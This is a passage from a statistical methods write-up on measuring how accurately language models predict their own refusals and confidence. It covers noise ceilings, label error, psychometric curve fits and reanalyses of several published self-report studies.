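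When only the model's text output is available, the distance and the check can both come from running ten wordings of each request ten times each. The empirical logit from five of the wordings gives the distance. The check is how often the majority response to each of the other five falls on the opposite side of the boundary. Using separate wordings keeps the same chance results from affecting both measurements.

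| Access | One-token answer | Long response, or reasoning first | Flips to check it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Empirical logit from repeated sampling | Empirical logit, with responses sorted by side | Typos and paraphrases |
| Text and log-probabilities | Logit margin, averaged over the order of options | Empirical logit | Typos and paraphrases |
| Open weights | Logit margin, with flip dose where shifts differ in size between cases | Empirical logit for the close cases, and probe distance from before the response for the clear ones | Typos, paraphrases, batching, compressed copies and steering |

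## Errors near the boundary that the measurement itself creates

A plot of self-report errors against a sound distance measure may peak at the boundary and fall off on both sides. This shape is expected if the model's errors cluster near the boundary, but it can also appear when the model's reports are equally unreliable at every distance. The measured "true answer" is least certain near the boundary, so some of the apparent errors there come from the measurement.

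### The accuracy ceiling

If a model refuses a request 60% of the time, the best yes/no prediction of whether the model will refuse on a single trial is "yes", which is right 60% of the time. For a refusal rate of p, the highest achievable accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p. This is 90% for a request the model refuses nine times out of ten and 50% for a request on the boundary. So even a perfect self-report makes most of its errors near the boundary when it is scored on single trials.

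Correcting for this requires subtracting the unavoidable errors and then dividing the remainder by the difference between the two outcomes' probabilities. Suppose a model's reports name the wrong side of the boundary 5% of the time at every distance. At a refusal rate of 60%, the error rate on single trials is 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 41%. At 90%, it is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%. Subtracting the unavoidable 40% and 10% leaves 1 and 4 percentage points, which makes the model look more accurate near the boundary. The remainder is smaller there because naming the wrong side adds few errors when both outcomes are almost equally likely. Dividing by the differences in probability (0.2 and 0.8) gives the correct 5% in both cases.

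Neuroscientists who score AI models on how well they predict brain recordings call this kind of limit a noise ceiling. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling in various settings, which makes a model look closer to perfect than it is. For yes/no behaviour, the simplest estimate is the share of trials with the more common outcome, and it is too high. If a model refuses a request exactly half the time, this share averages 69% over five trials, although the real ceiling is 50%.

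In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) calculated how high a correlation measurement noise would allow in a study where models predicted their own rates of behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. For each model and test, they simulated pairs of repeat measurements from the recorded rates and trial counts. The square root of the correlation between the repeats is the ceiling, the highest correlation that predictions could reach with the measured behaviour. They dropped results where the correlation between repeats was below 0.5, because a poor prediction there could mean only that there was little to predict. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour, and the median result was 27% of its ceiling. The ceilings may be slightly too high because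 the simulation treats chance variation in the recorded rates as real, but measurement noise cannot explain most of the shortfall.

### Wrong labels

Researchers often run several trials and take the majority outcome as the true answer. A perfect report could then seemingly score 100%, but the majority itself may fall on the wrong side. With five trials and a refusal rate of 0.6, this happens if the model refuses at most twice:

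0.4⁵ + 5(0.6)(0.4⁴) + 10(0.6²)(0.4³) = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317

At a refusal rate of 0.9, it is much less likely:

0.1⁵ + 5(0.9)(0.1⁴) + 10(0.9²)(0.1³) = 0.0086

So the label is wrong 32% of the time in the first case and 0.9% in the second. Let q be the chance of a wrong label and e the chance of a wrong report. If the two are independent, the report and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

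apparent error = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = e + (1 − 2e)q

For a uniform report error of 5%, this gives an apparent error of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.317 = 34% near the boundary and 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0086 = 6% far from it. The same calculation applies to a single trial, with q = 1 − p. The table shows this reporter's apparent error; its true error is 5% in every row.

| Refusal rate | Scored on one trial | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
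|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41% | 34% | 19% |
| 70% | 32% | 20% | 7% |
| 80% | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 14% | 6% | 5% |

Refusal rates of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give the same figures, so the false clustering appears on both sides of the boundary. More trials make the peak narrower but do not remove it. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) describes a simulation in which 24% of labels were wrong, mostly near the boundary. The paper's main result is that such errors need not harm a classifier trained on the labels. Single-trial labels may therefore be good enough for training a refusal probe, even though they distort a plot of self-report errors.

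An average over all prompts can understate the error near the boundary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and had a judge model label each response as refusal, partial help or full help. For a Llama model, the majority label from five responses matched the majority label from all 20 on 96.3% of prompts. But 68% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times, so every mismatch fell among the other 32%, where about one prompt in nine was mismatched. The true mismatch rate is probably higher, because the five responses were among the 20 they were compared with.

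An example from Zeng, Assis and Wang's *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) shows how much one label can depend on chance. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether a change to a prompt would affect whether its code used explicit loops. Two of five programs used loops before the change and all five did afterwards, so the majority changed and the correct answer was "yes", but Opus answered "no". If Opus's true rate of loop use with the original prompt is 40%, another five programs would have a loop majority 32% of the time, and in those cases the same "no" would usually count as correct.

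### Recovering the error rate

If q is known, one can solve the formula for the report's own error rate:

e = (apparent error − q) / (1 − 2q)

With five trials and a refusal rate of 60%, the apparent error of 33.6% becomes (0.336 − 0.317)/0.365 = 5%. The correction also magnifies mistakes, so if the apparent error is off by 3 points, e is off by 8. At the boundary the denominator is zero, so no correction is possible. The correction also depends on q, which has to be calculated from an estimated refusal rate, so it works better for groups of requests than for single ones.

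*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) similarly argues against treating a majority vote as the truth. Any pattern of votes can arise under either true label, so a calculation should allow for both labels instead of setting the probability of one to zero.

More trials reduce q, but the number needed grows quickly near the boundary. Keeping the label's error rate to about 2% takes around 100 trials at a refusal rate of 60% and 400 at 55%. Running this many on every request would waste most of the trials, so a researcher could make each request ten times, then run another hundred trials on those with two to eight refusals. The researcher has to fix the size of the second batch in advance, because stopping once one side looks clearly ahead would favour whichever side was ahead by luck. The second batch should determine only the label, since distances based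 on different numbers of trials are not comparable.

Another option is to ask the model for a probability, such as "How often would you refuse this?", and compare it with the measured rate. Zeng and colleagues score such reports as one minus the squared difference. When Opus gave a 92% chance that its code would call certain functions and only one of five programs did, it scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 0.48. This avoids a forced choice of side, but chance variation in the measured rate still adds p(1 − p)/n to the average squared difference, and that is largest at the boundary. Let p̂ be the measured rate from n trials and r the reported one. On average,

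(r − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

equals the squared difference between r and the true rate. In the example it is 0.518 − 0.040 = 0.478.

### Separate trials for the label and the distance

Using the same trials to label requests and to measure how close they are to the boundary can make errors cluster near the boundary even when every request is equally far from it. Suppose a model refuses each of many requests 90% of the time, and its self-reports are wrong 5% of the time. A researcher makes each request five times, takes the majority response as the label, and calls a request "close" if it got two or three refusals. About 8% of requests will look close. One in ten of these has two refusals and therefore the wrong label, which raises the apparent error rate among close requests to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14%, compared with 5% among the rest.

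The remedy is to use separate sets of five trials for the distance and the label. Wrong labels are then equally common in both groups, and the apparent error is 6% in each. Separate trials do not help with requests that really are close to the boundary, because their labels still have a high chance of being wrong.

The labels also depend on the judge. Larsen found 154 prompts to which a Qwen model gave the same response five times, but the judge labelled those responses inconsistently for nine of the prompts. A second judge helps show how much this matters. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares two sets of labels for 1,065 test items. The model under test was wrong on 39.9% of the 37 items where the labels differed and 12.2% of the others, but those 37 items accounted for only 11% of all errors.

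Leaving out responses that judges disagree about is a poor solution, because a study of the boundary would lose its most important cases. When Larsen kept only responses on which two judges agreed, the share of prompts with inconsistent labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns that this filter may also remove real variation, because borderline responses are the ones judges disagree about.

### When the report and the distance share a signal

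Suppose a model is asked whether it would refuse a request, and its logit margin between "yes" and "no" always has the right sign but a size unrelated to how close the request is to the state boundary. If the answer is sampled at temperature 1, it is wrong 50% of the time when the margin is near zero, 27% at 1 nat and 2% at 4 nats. The errors therefore cluster strongly when plotted against the report's own margin, even though the error rate is the same at every distance from the state boundary. To avoid this, the distance has to be measured in a separate conversation in which a user makes the request.

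Two statistics computed from the same responses can also be correlated because of how they are calculated. Larsen found that prompts with more full compliance had less consistent labels, with rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70, and concluded that models respond less consistently to borderline requests. But the models refused most prompts, and when a model usually refuses a prompt, each helpful response makes that prompt's labels less consistent by definition. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) computes both accuracy and consistency from the probabilities of a question's answer options. With four options, zero consistency means each has a probability of 25%, so accuracy must also be 25%.

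A shared cause can have the same effect even when the two measurements have no numbers in common. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied tests of whether uncertainty scores predict wrong answers. Several uncertainty scores depend on the length of the answer, and so do several automatic methods of marking answers right or wrong. With those marking methods, the number of tokens or characters in an answer predicted whether it was marked wrong about as well as uncertainty scores did. Language models used as judges agreed better with human markers, and under their marking, length was the worst predictor.

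Santilli and colleagues also proved that errors in marking that are unrelated to the uncertainty score only add noise to its AUROC and, at worst, pull it towards 0.5. Errors that are related to the score can raise or lower the AUROC. In a refusal study, for example, a probe might place short requests close to the boundary while the judge tends to misread the responses to them. Researchers can check for this by having people label a sample of responses at each distance, and by comparing requests of similar length.

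The request's wording is a shared signal, since the model can use it to guess what chatbots generally do. Song and colleagues controlled for this with nearly identical models. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model about itself and about "capable AI agents in general". The answers about agents in general predicted the model's own behaviour slightly better (0.28 against 0.24).

### Human difficulty ratings

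People tend to rate a request "borderline" when it is ambiguous or they disagree about it. Such requests may also be hard for a judge to label and for the model to describe, so errors may peak at "borderline" even if the model treats them all the same way. The peak would then reflect the human scale and would not show that errors cluster around the model's boundary.

How hard a question is for people is related to how hard it is for models, but the two can differ a great deal. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of language models that grade pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed on a question and how well the models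 did on it.

A difficulty probe can have the same problem. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of 60 models. The probes predicted human difficulty ratings well, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 on competition maths, but did much worse on difficulty measured from models' performance. An accurate difficulty probe may therefore measure distance on the human scale rather than how difficult the problem is for the model.

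Asking the model to rate difficulty does not solve this either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' difficulty estimates agreed more with each other than with the actual difficulty for students. According to *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a model's estimate predicts another model's performance about as well as it predicts its own. The remedy is to measure where this model's behaviour changes, and to use human ratings only to choose a varied set of requests.

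### Simulating a uniform-noise reporter

These effects can occur together, and a separate formula for each may not account for how they combine. It is safer to run an artificial reporter with uniform errors through the whole analysis.

1. For each request, draw a plausible true refusal rate given its recorded trials. Using the recorded share itself would treat three refusals out of three as a certainty.
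2. Simulate new trials at that rate, with the same number of trials and wordings as in the real study, and add judge errors at their measured rate.
3. Simulate reports that name the true side of the boundary but are wrong with probability e, whatever the distance.
4. Compute labels, distances and groups exactly as for the real data. Adjust e until the overall apparent error rate matches the real one.
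5. Repeat this a thousand times and record the range of apparent error rates in each distance group.

Uniform noise can explain the peak if the real error rate near the boundary is within the simulated range, but noise of this kind is not enough if the rate is clearly above that range. The first step needs an assumption about how refusal rates are distributed. The choice of assumption matters a lot when each request has only a few trials, so it is worth trying several.

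### The refusal-prediction study

Gondil's study is a good test because it reports much lower accuracy near the boundary. It used 300 requests, each in three wordings, with one prediction and one trial per wording. The table groups the requests by how many of the three wordings the model refused and gives the percentage of correct predictions for each group. Llama had some extra trials, so the counts in the second column do not always apply to it.

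| Group | Refusals out of 3 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| Leaning safe | 1 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Leaning harmful | 2 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Harmful | 3 | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| All | | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

The same trials determine a request's group and whether the predictions about it were correct. In the two outer groups, all three wordings of a request have the same outcome, so a reporter that gives the same answer for all three can be right every time. In the leaning groups, one outcome differs from the other two, so that reporter can be right at most two-thirds of the time. If it named a request's usual outcome 96% of the time at every distance from the boundary, it would score 96% in the outer groups and 65% in the leaning groups, close to GPT-5.2's results. GPT-5.2's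 accuracies imply 70 to 76 errors on its 75 leaning requests, and always naming the usual outcome would have produced 75. The lower accuracy in the leaning groups is therefore no evidence that GPT-5.2's reports got worse near the boundary.

Sonnet 4.5 did better than a reporter that gives one answer per request. Each Claude model had 32 to 38 leaning requests, so such a reporter would have made at least 32 errors, while Sonnet 4.5 made only about 20 to 25. Its predictions must have differed between wordings of the same request, and it tended to predict refusal for the wordings it refused. If it always refuses some wordings and always helps with others, a perfect reporter could score 100% in every group, and Sonnet 4.5's errors really do cluster. If the outcome for each wording also varies by chance, the highest possible score is lower and the clustering is weaker or absent. Repeating each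 wording several times would show which is true.

Having only three trials per request also explains the near absence of refusal rates between 40% and 60% noted earlier. If a model refused 100 requests half the time in every wording, about 75 would land in the leaning groups, 25 in the outer groups and none in the middle. GPT-5.2 had exactly 75 leaning requests, so a third of the whole set could lie on the boundary. Larsen, with 20 responses per prompt, found that for 7.9% of prompts the most common label covered only 40 to 60% of responses. However, Larsen tested smaller models with three possible labels, and many of the unstable prompts were about copyright, which is not among Gondil's topics.

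The trial counts mostly confirm the three-trial design. The appendix lists 900 trials for each of three models, which is three per request, and 1,070 for Llama. These add up to 3,770, but the stated total is 3,754. The one result in the middle range that doesn't fit the design is Sonnet 4.5's 50% prediction accuracy on a question about the chemical composition of explosives, since three scored trials cannot give 50%. Perhaps one of them is among the 16 missing from the total, which would leave two.

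The reported loss of sensitivity has a similar problem. For GPT-5.2, d′ falls from 1.78 in the safe group to 0.51 in the leaning-safe group. But the safe group contains no refusals, so its hit rate cannot be measured. Gondil's correction for extreme values sets that rate to 50%, which makes the 1.78 roughly the group's 96.4% accuracy expressed as a z-score.

The harm levels people assigned in advance are also misleading, because they make Sonnet 4's errors appear to cluster around the middle of the scale. Its error rates imply 27 errors in 300 trials on "borderline" requests, 31 in 150 on "likely harmful" ones, and only 5 in the 450 trials at the other three levels. But the models almost never refused the borderline requests, so nearly all of Sonnet 4's 27 errors on them must be false predictions of refusal.

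The direction of the errors is much better evidence. Sonnet 4 falsely predicted refusal 60 times and compliance only 3 times. Chance outcomes near the boundary would produce errors in both directions, unless nearly all the close requests lay on the refusing side. At least 34 of the 63 errors also concerned requests that Sonnet 4 did not refuse in any wording. If it refuses a request half the time, it would comply with every wording only one time in eight, so chance can explain few of these errors. Sonnet 4's report criterion most likely lies on the helpful side of its state boundary.

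Llama's bias towards predicting refusal, described earlier, is even clearer. Gondil suggests that Llama had few leaning requests because it predicts refusal so often, but the requests were grouped only by what Llama did, not by what it predicted. The data therefore support a displaced criterion for Llama and Sonnet 4, and some ability in both Claude models to tell which wordings they would refuse. They do not show that errors cluster near the boundary, or that few requests lie close to it.

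## Telling uniform noise, bias and clustering apart

A single curve can describe all three patterns of error, and fitting it to a model's self-reports shows how much of each is present. Suppose that the answer to "Would you refuse this request?" depends on an internal estimate of the request's signed distance d. The estimate misses d by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model answers "yes" if the estimate is above α. The chance of a "yes" is then Φ((d − α)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, as in the flip formula. Some answers may also ignore the request altogether. If a share γ of all answers is "yes" regardless of the request, and a share λ is "no" regardless, then

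P("yes" | d) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) Φ((d − α)/σ)

Psychologists fit curves of this form, which they call psychometric functions, to people's judgements of faint or similar stimuli.

Uniform noise appears in γ and λ. Far from the boundary, the only false reports left are automatic answers, which are "yes" on the helpful side and "no" on the refusing side. If γ and λ are both 10%, a fifth of the answers ignore the request, and half of those are correct by chance. Bias appears in α, the distance from the state boundary to the report criterion. Clustering appears in σ, which sets the width of the zone where reports change from mostly "no" to mostly "yes".

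A false report is a "yes" below zero or a "no" above it, so the error rate is

- γ + (1 − γ − λ) Φ((d − α)/σ) where d is negative
- λ + (1 − γ − λ) Φ((α − d)/σ) where d is positive

The table gives the error rates of three reporters. The noisy one has γ = λ = 10%, α = 0 and a negligible σ. The clustered one has α = 0 and σ = 1, and the biased one has α = 1 and σ = 0.25. Neither the clustered nor the biased reporter gives automatic answers.

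| Signed distance | Noise | Clustering | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10% | 2.3% | 0% |
| −1 | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 10% | 31% | 0% |
| +0.5 | 10% | 31% | 98% |
| +1 | 10% | 16% | 50% |
| +2 | 10% | 2.3% | 0% |

If the researcher has only the unsigned distance, and equal numbers of cases lie on each side, the biased reporter's error rates become 49% at 0.5, 25% at 1 and 0% at 2. These rates fall with distance, as the clustered reporter's do, and a clustering curve with a larger σ near the boundary would fit them fairly well. An unsigned distance therefore cannot separate bias from clustering. Knowing the true answer for each case would supply the sign, but true answers are least reliable near the boundary, where the sign matters most.

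### Several patterns at once

Real reporters will often combine the patterns. For a reporter with γ = λ = 5%, α = 0.5 and σ = 1, the error rates at the six distances in the table are 6, 11, 19, 50, 33 and 11%. The rate never drops below 5%, and errors occur on both sides but more often on the refusing side. Estimating the four parameters, with their uncertainty, is more useful than trying to assign this reporter a single pattern.

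Even signed distance can mislead if the criterion differs between kinds of request. Suppose a model's criterion is at +1 for questions about weapons and at −1 for questions about medicine, with no noise. If equal numbers of both are plotted together, the error rate is 50% within a distance of 1 on either side of the boundary and zero beyond. This looks like clustering, but two opposite biases produce it. Estimating α separately for each topic avoids the mistake, as with the switching points for different coloured objects.

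Taken further, every request might have its own criterion. If these criteria follow a bell curve around α, the pooled reports follow exactly the same formula as before, with

σ² = (spread between requests)² + (noise within a request)²

Asking the self-report question several times about each request separates the noise within a request from the spread between requests. If a request close to the boundary always gets the same wrong report, its error comes from the spread between requests. Taking the majority of many repeated reports removes only the noise within a request. With a spread of 0.8 and noise of 0.6, σ is 1 and the error rate at a distance of 0.5 is 31%. Taking the majority would lower it only to 27%.

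### A plateau mistaken for a displaced criterion

The closest published application of such a curve to language models is *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studies decisions about when to act. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A fixed rule scores the evidence in each question from −3 to +3 by how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal, and the correct answer is "yes" when the score is positive. The paper fits a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape as Φ, to the answers of each of 44 open models. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the score where it crosses one half is the criterion.

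These are judgements about rooms and tools, so the boundary belongs to the task rather than the model. But the results are a good warning for anyone who fits self-reports. Dong and colleagues could determine the criterion well for 21 models answering without a chain of reasoning. Of these, 18 had a positive criterion, meaning that they said "yes" too rarely. The median shares of "yes" answers across the 21 models were as follows.

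| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of "yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The answers jump between −1 and 0 and stay roughly level on either side. In the four-parameter curve, γ would be about 15%, λ about 50%, and the switch would lie slightly on the permissive side, because models accepted tools that overshoot and leave the situation no better. A logistic curve, which has no γ or λ, crosses one half at about +2.4 when drawn through these seven medians, so the low plateau on the right looks like a large shift towards caution. Dong and colleagues themselves attribute the sign of the criterion to the height of the plateau. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half.

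The missing "yes" answers on the right are also not random. Nine models answered all the questions again with a different random seed and gave the same answer to 93–100% of them. Their errors are about equally common at every positive score, as uniform noise would be, but evidently depend on something about the question. Repeating questions would test whether the same is true of self-reports, and the next step would be to look for a feature that the wrongly reported requests share.

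Unequal values of γ and λ also separate α from the point where half the reports are "yes". With γ = 0 and λ = 20%, that point lies at α + 0.32σ. A bias toward one answer word can cause such an imbalance. Dong and colleagues measured this word preference by reversing some questions, for example asking whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. As with the order of two options, the average of the criteria for the two wordings is the real threshold, and half their difference is the word preference. In 4 of 16 models, the word preference was 3 to 4 units and the threshold was within one unit of zero, while the other 12 remained cautious after the correction. A refusal study could ask both "Would you refuse this?" and "Would you help with this?" If the criteria were +1.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be displaced by 0.5 and the word preference would be 1.

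### Fitting the curve

For self-reports, the fit needs a signed distance for each request and one or more self-reports, obtained in separate conversations.

1. For any values of γ, λ, α and σ, the formula gives each request a probability P of a "yes". If k of its n reports are "yes", the log-likelihood is the sum over requests of k log P + (n − k) log(1 − P). Find the values that make this sum largest.
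2. Fit simpler versions too. Noise alone has α = 0 and a very small σ, bias alone has a free α and a very small σ, and clustering alone has α = 0 and a free σ. Keep γ and λ free in all of them, because otherwise one stray answer to a clear request can rule out a version that is nearly right.
3. Compare the versions on requests that were not part of the fit. The full curve always fits its own data at least as well as the simpler ones, so that comparison is not informative.
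4. Draw requests at random with replacement, keeping all the wordings and reports of a request together, and fit the curve again. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates give an interval for each parameter.

Dong and colleagues tested whether the logistic curve predicted answers to new situations better than a step with one rate of "yes" on each side of the boundary. The curve was reliably better in only 3 of 21 models. The data support a difference between the two sides but provide little evidence about how answers change with distance.

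The fourth step draws whole requests because repeated reports about one request, like repeated trials of one wording, are not independent. Dong and colleagues likewise resampled whole situations. Splitting the data by situation instead of by tool lowered the estimated reliability of the slope from 0.96 to 0.91 and of the criterion from 0.99 to 0.97.

Simulations like the one for uniform noise can also check the fit. If the fit classifies a simulated reporter with pure bias as clustered, it might misclassify a real one the same way.

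### How many cases

Close cases determine α and σ. By standard large-sample theory, 100 requests spread evenly within 2σ of the criterion, with one report each, give standard errors of about 0.15σ for α and 0.17σ for σ. With 400 requests, both errors are half as large. These figures assume that γ and λ are already known, so the standard errors in a real study would be somewhat larger.

Estimating γ and λ requires clear cases. Without them, the data stop before the curve levels off, so a large σ looks much like a high rate of automatic answers. Even if a hundred clear requests produce no false reports, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. Each side of the boundary needs its own hundred requests.

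A simpler study might compare only the error rates of a close and a distant group on each side of the boundary. It would need about 120 requests per group, or 480 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 16% and 5% at the 5% significance level. Most collections of test requests contain far too few close ones. Gondil's 300 requests included only 32 to 38 in the two leaning groups for each Claude model. Researchers can find more by running a quick first pass over a large pool, or by rewording requests until the model's behaviour starts to vary, and then measuring the distances from scratch.

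### An unreliable distance

Fitting reports against distance avoids assigning each request a hard label, but error in the measured distance can make correct reports look wrong near the boundary. Suppose a model's self-reports are perfect and the measured distance differs from the true one by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If true distances are spread evenly over a wide range, the fitted σ is 1. At a measured distance of 0.5 on either side, 31% of the reports seem to be wrong, the same share as for the clustered reporter in the first table. The fit therefore establishes clustering only if σ is clearly larger than the error in the distance can explain.

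When the set is unbalanced, an unreliable distance can also create bias. Let m be the average true distance, u the standard deviation of the measurement error, and r the reliability, which is the share of the variance in measured distances that comes from true ones. If distances and errors both follow bell curves, and automatic answers are absent, the fit gives

apparent criterion = m + (α − m)/r

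apparent width = √(σ² + r u²) / r

Measurement error can make an accurate, unbiased model look both biased and clustered. Extreme measurements tend to be partly due to error, so the true distance usually lies closer to the average than the measured one. Suppose most requests are ones the model refuses, with m = 1, and the true distances and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so that r is 0.5. A reporter with α = 0 and σ = 0.25 then appears to have a criterion at −1 and a width of 1.5.

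One can estimate r by splitting each request's trials into two halves, computing a distance from each half, and correlating the two distances across requests. If the correlation is q, the reliability of the full set is 2q/(1 + q). The better solution is to fit the behaviour and the reports together, treating each request's true distance as unknown and finding the distances and parameters that best explain both how often the model refused and what it reported. A balanced set of requests, with m = α, also helps because an unreliable distance then widens the curve without moving it.

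### What d′ and the criterion leave out

Many studies of language models report the signal detection statistics d′ and c instead of a curve. Both depend only on the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, which are averages over all the distances in the set.

In the invented table of a thousand requests at the start, the model with uniform noise reports "yes" for 90% of the requests it refuses and 10% of the others. The model with clustered errors has the same two rates, so both have a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0, and these statistics can't tell them apart. The biased model has an H of 80% and an F of zero, which gives a d′ of about 3.9 and a c of about +1.1 after a standard correction for rates of zero. So c reveals the bias, but it doesn't show where the criterion lies on the distance scale.

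The same reporter can also get very different scores on different sets of requests. With α = 0 and σ = 1, d′ is 1 if every request lies 0.5 from the boundary, 4 if every request lies 2 from it, and 1.9 for an equal mixture of the two. A model with a d′ of 4 may therefore have no better access to its own dispositions than one with a d′ of 1 if its requests were further from the boundary. The value of c also depends on the set. With a criterion at +1 and a small σ, c is strongly positive when all the requests lie between −1 and +1, and close to zero when they all lie more than 2 from the boundary.

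These statistics remain useful for comparing conditions on a fixed set of requests. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three sentence classification tasks, such as labelling sentences positive or negative. Some prompts described one of the two answers as highly risky. GPT-5 then gave the risky answer less often on all three tasks, with c at least 0.6 away from zero in the expected direction. The other models mostly shifted the same way, though less consistently. If instructions can move the criterion this easily, a self-report's bias depends partly on the prompt's wording, and researchers should keep any mention of consequences the same across a study.

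Changing the sampling temperature is a poor way to move the criterion. If the logit margin of a one-word self-report rises linearly with d, a higher temperature widens the curve without moving its midpoint. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) treated the average log-probability of an answer to an open trivia question as evidence that the answer was right. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2 shifted the criterion, but it also lowered accuracy and increased how well the evidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Because the temperature changed the answers themselves, the task was no longer the same at the two settings.

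### Confidence in a report

A researcher can also ask the model how confident it is in each self-report. If confidence is higher for true reports than for false ones, it would help users decide which to check. But a large difference may only reflect an easy test set, because clear cases give the model more information to base its confidence on.

Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ at which an ideal observer's confidence ratings would best match the observed ones. Dividing meta-d′ by the real d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. A model with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.6 has an M-ratio of 0.8. On their sentence tasks, Servajean and Servajean found M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90, using 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each estimate. The more common measure, AUROC of confidence, mostly followed d′, with a rank correlation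 of 0.9. In one comparison, DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on the task of telling spoken from written sentences.

Meta-d′ still averages over distance. Uniform noise would lower the M-ratio if the model reported as much confidence in its stray answers as in its others. Clustered errors combined with inconsistent use of the confidence scale would lower it too. A model with a strongly displaced criterion can still have an M-ratio near 1. Like d′, meta-d′ is a summary to report alongside the curve.

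It also requires a choice between two answers. A question such as "Would you refuse this?" offers one, but an open question does not. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that researchers who use "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of answers, which forces the ratio close to 1. His replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

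I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

Here H is entropy and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that entropy. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions.

Marking errors distorted an earlier version of the same study, which reported a perfect inverse ranking between models' accuracy and how informative their confidence was. The automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed to find the right answer inside a longer sentence. With corrected marks, the inverse ranking weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other. Mistral's sensitivity also fell from 1.48 to 1.12, below Llama-3-Instruct's 1.35, which reversed the order of the two models. This casts doubt on Cacioli's temperature study where it ranked Mistral well above Llama,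 because it used similar marking.

### Abstaining below 60%

An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues gives an unusually clear case of a displaced criterion. A Qwen model first judged which of two noise patches had higher contrast. The researchers then showed it the image, the question and its own answer, and had it choose between giving that answer to the user and abstaining. They told it to abstain if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct, "although this will disappoint the user".

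One can treat each choice to answer or abstain as a self-report about whether the answer is at least 60% likely to be correct. The state boundary is then the margin at which 60% of answers are right. The model's original answers were right 92.2% of the time, so it should have given most of them. But it abstained on 87.7% of trials, even though 91.2% of its original answers on those trials were right. It answered on the other 12.3%, and 99.95% of those answers were right.

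The average accuracy of the abstained answers limits how many abstentions can have been justified. Let f be the share of abstentions where the chance of being correct was below 60%. Even if every other abstained answer was certain to be right, the average could be at most 0.6f + (1 − f). The average was 91.2%, so f is at most 22%. At least 78% of the abstentions, or 68% of all trials, were therefore false reports that the chance of being correct was below 60%. By the same reasoning, at most about one in 800 of the answers the model gave had a chance below 60%, so almost all the errors were unjustified abstentions.

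The model ordered the cases much better than it placed its criterion, so the main fault was in α, although σ was not zero. The size of the logit margin predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the real difference in contrast, and using both gave 0.843. Among images with similar contrast differences, the model still abstained more often when its margin was small. Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's choices with a rule that abstains on the trials with the smallest margins, and the two agreed on 91.6% of trials. If the rule abstains as often as the model did, chance would give 78% agreement, and about two-thirds of the model's answers were on the 12.3% of trials with the largest margins.

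They call the policy conservative and nearly optimal. It is nearly optimal only for that number of abstentions, since the ideal rule would have raised accuracy on the answers given by just 0.05 percentage points. The policy followed the 60% instruction poorly. The size of the displacement is also weak evidence about the model in general, because they chose the 60% wording by trial after looser prompts made the model answer nearly always and stricter ones made it abstain nearly always. "A" stood for answering and "B" for abstaining, so a preference for the letter B may account for part of the effect. Swapping the letters would measure that part. If the displacement stayed the same from one set of images to the next, users could correct it by relabelling the threshold, which would not fix a model that ranks its cases in the wrong order.

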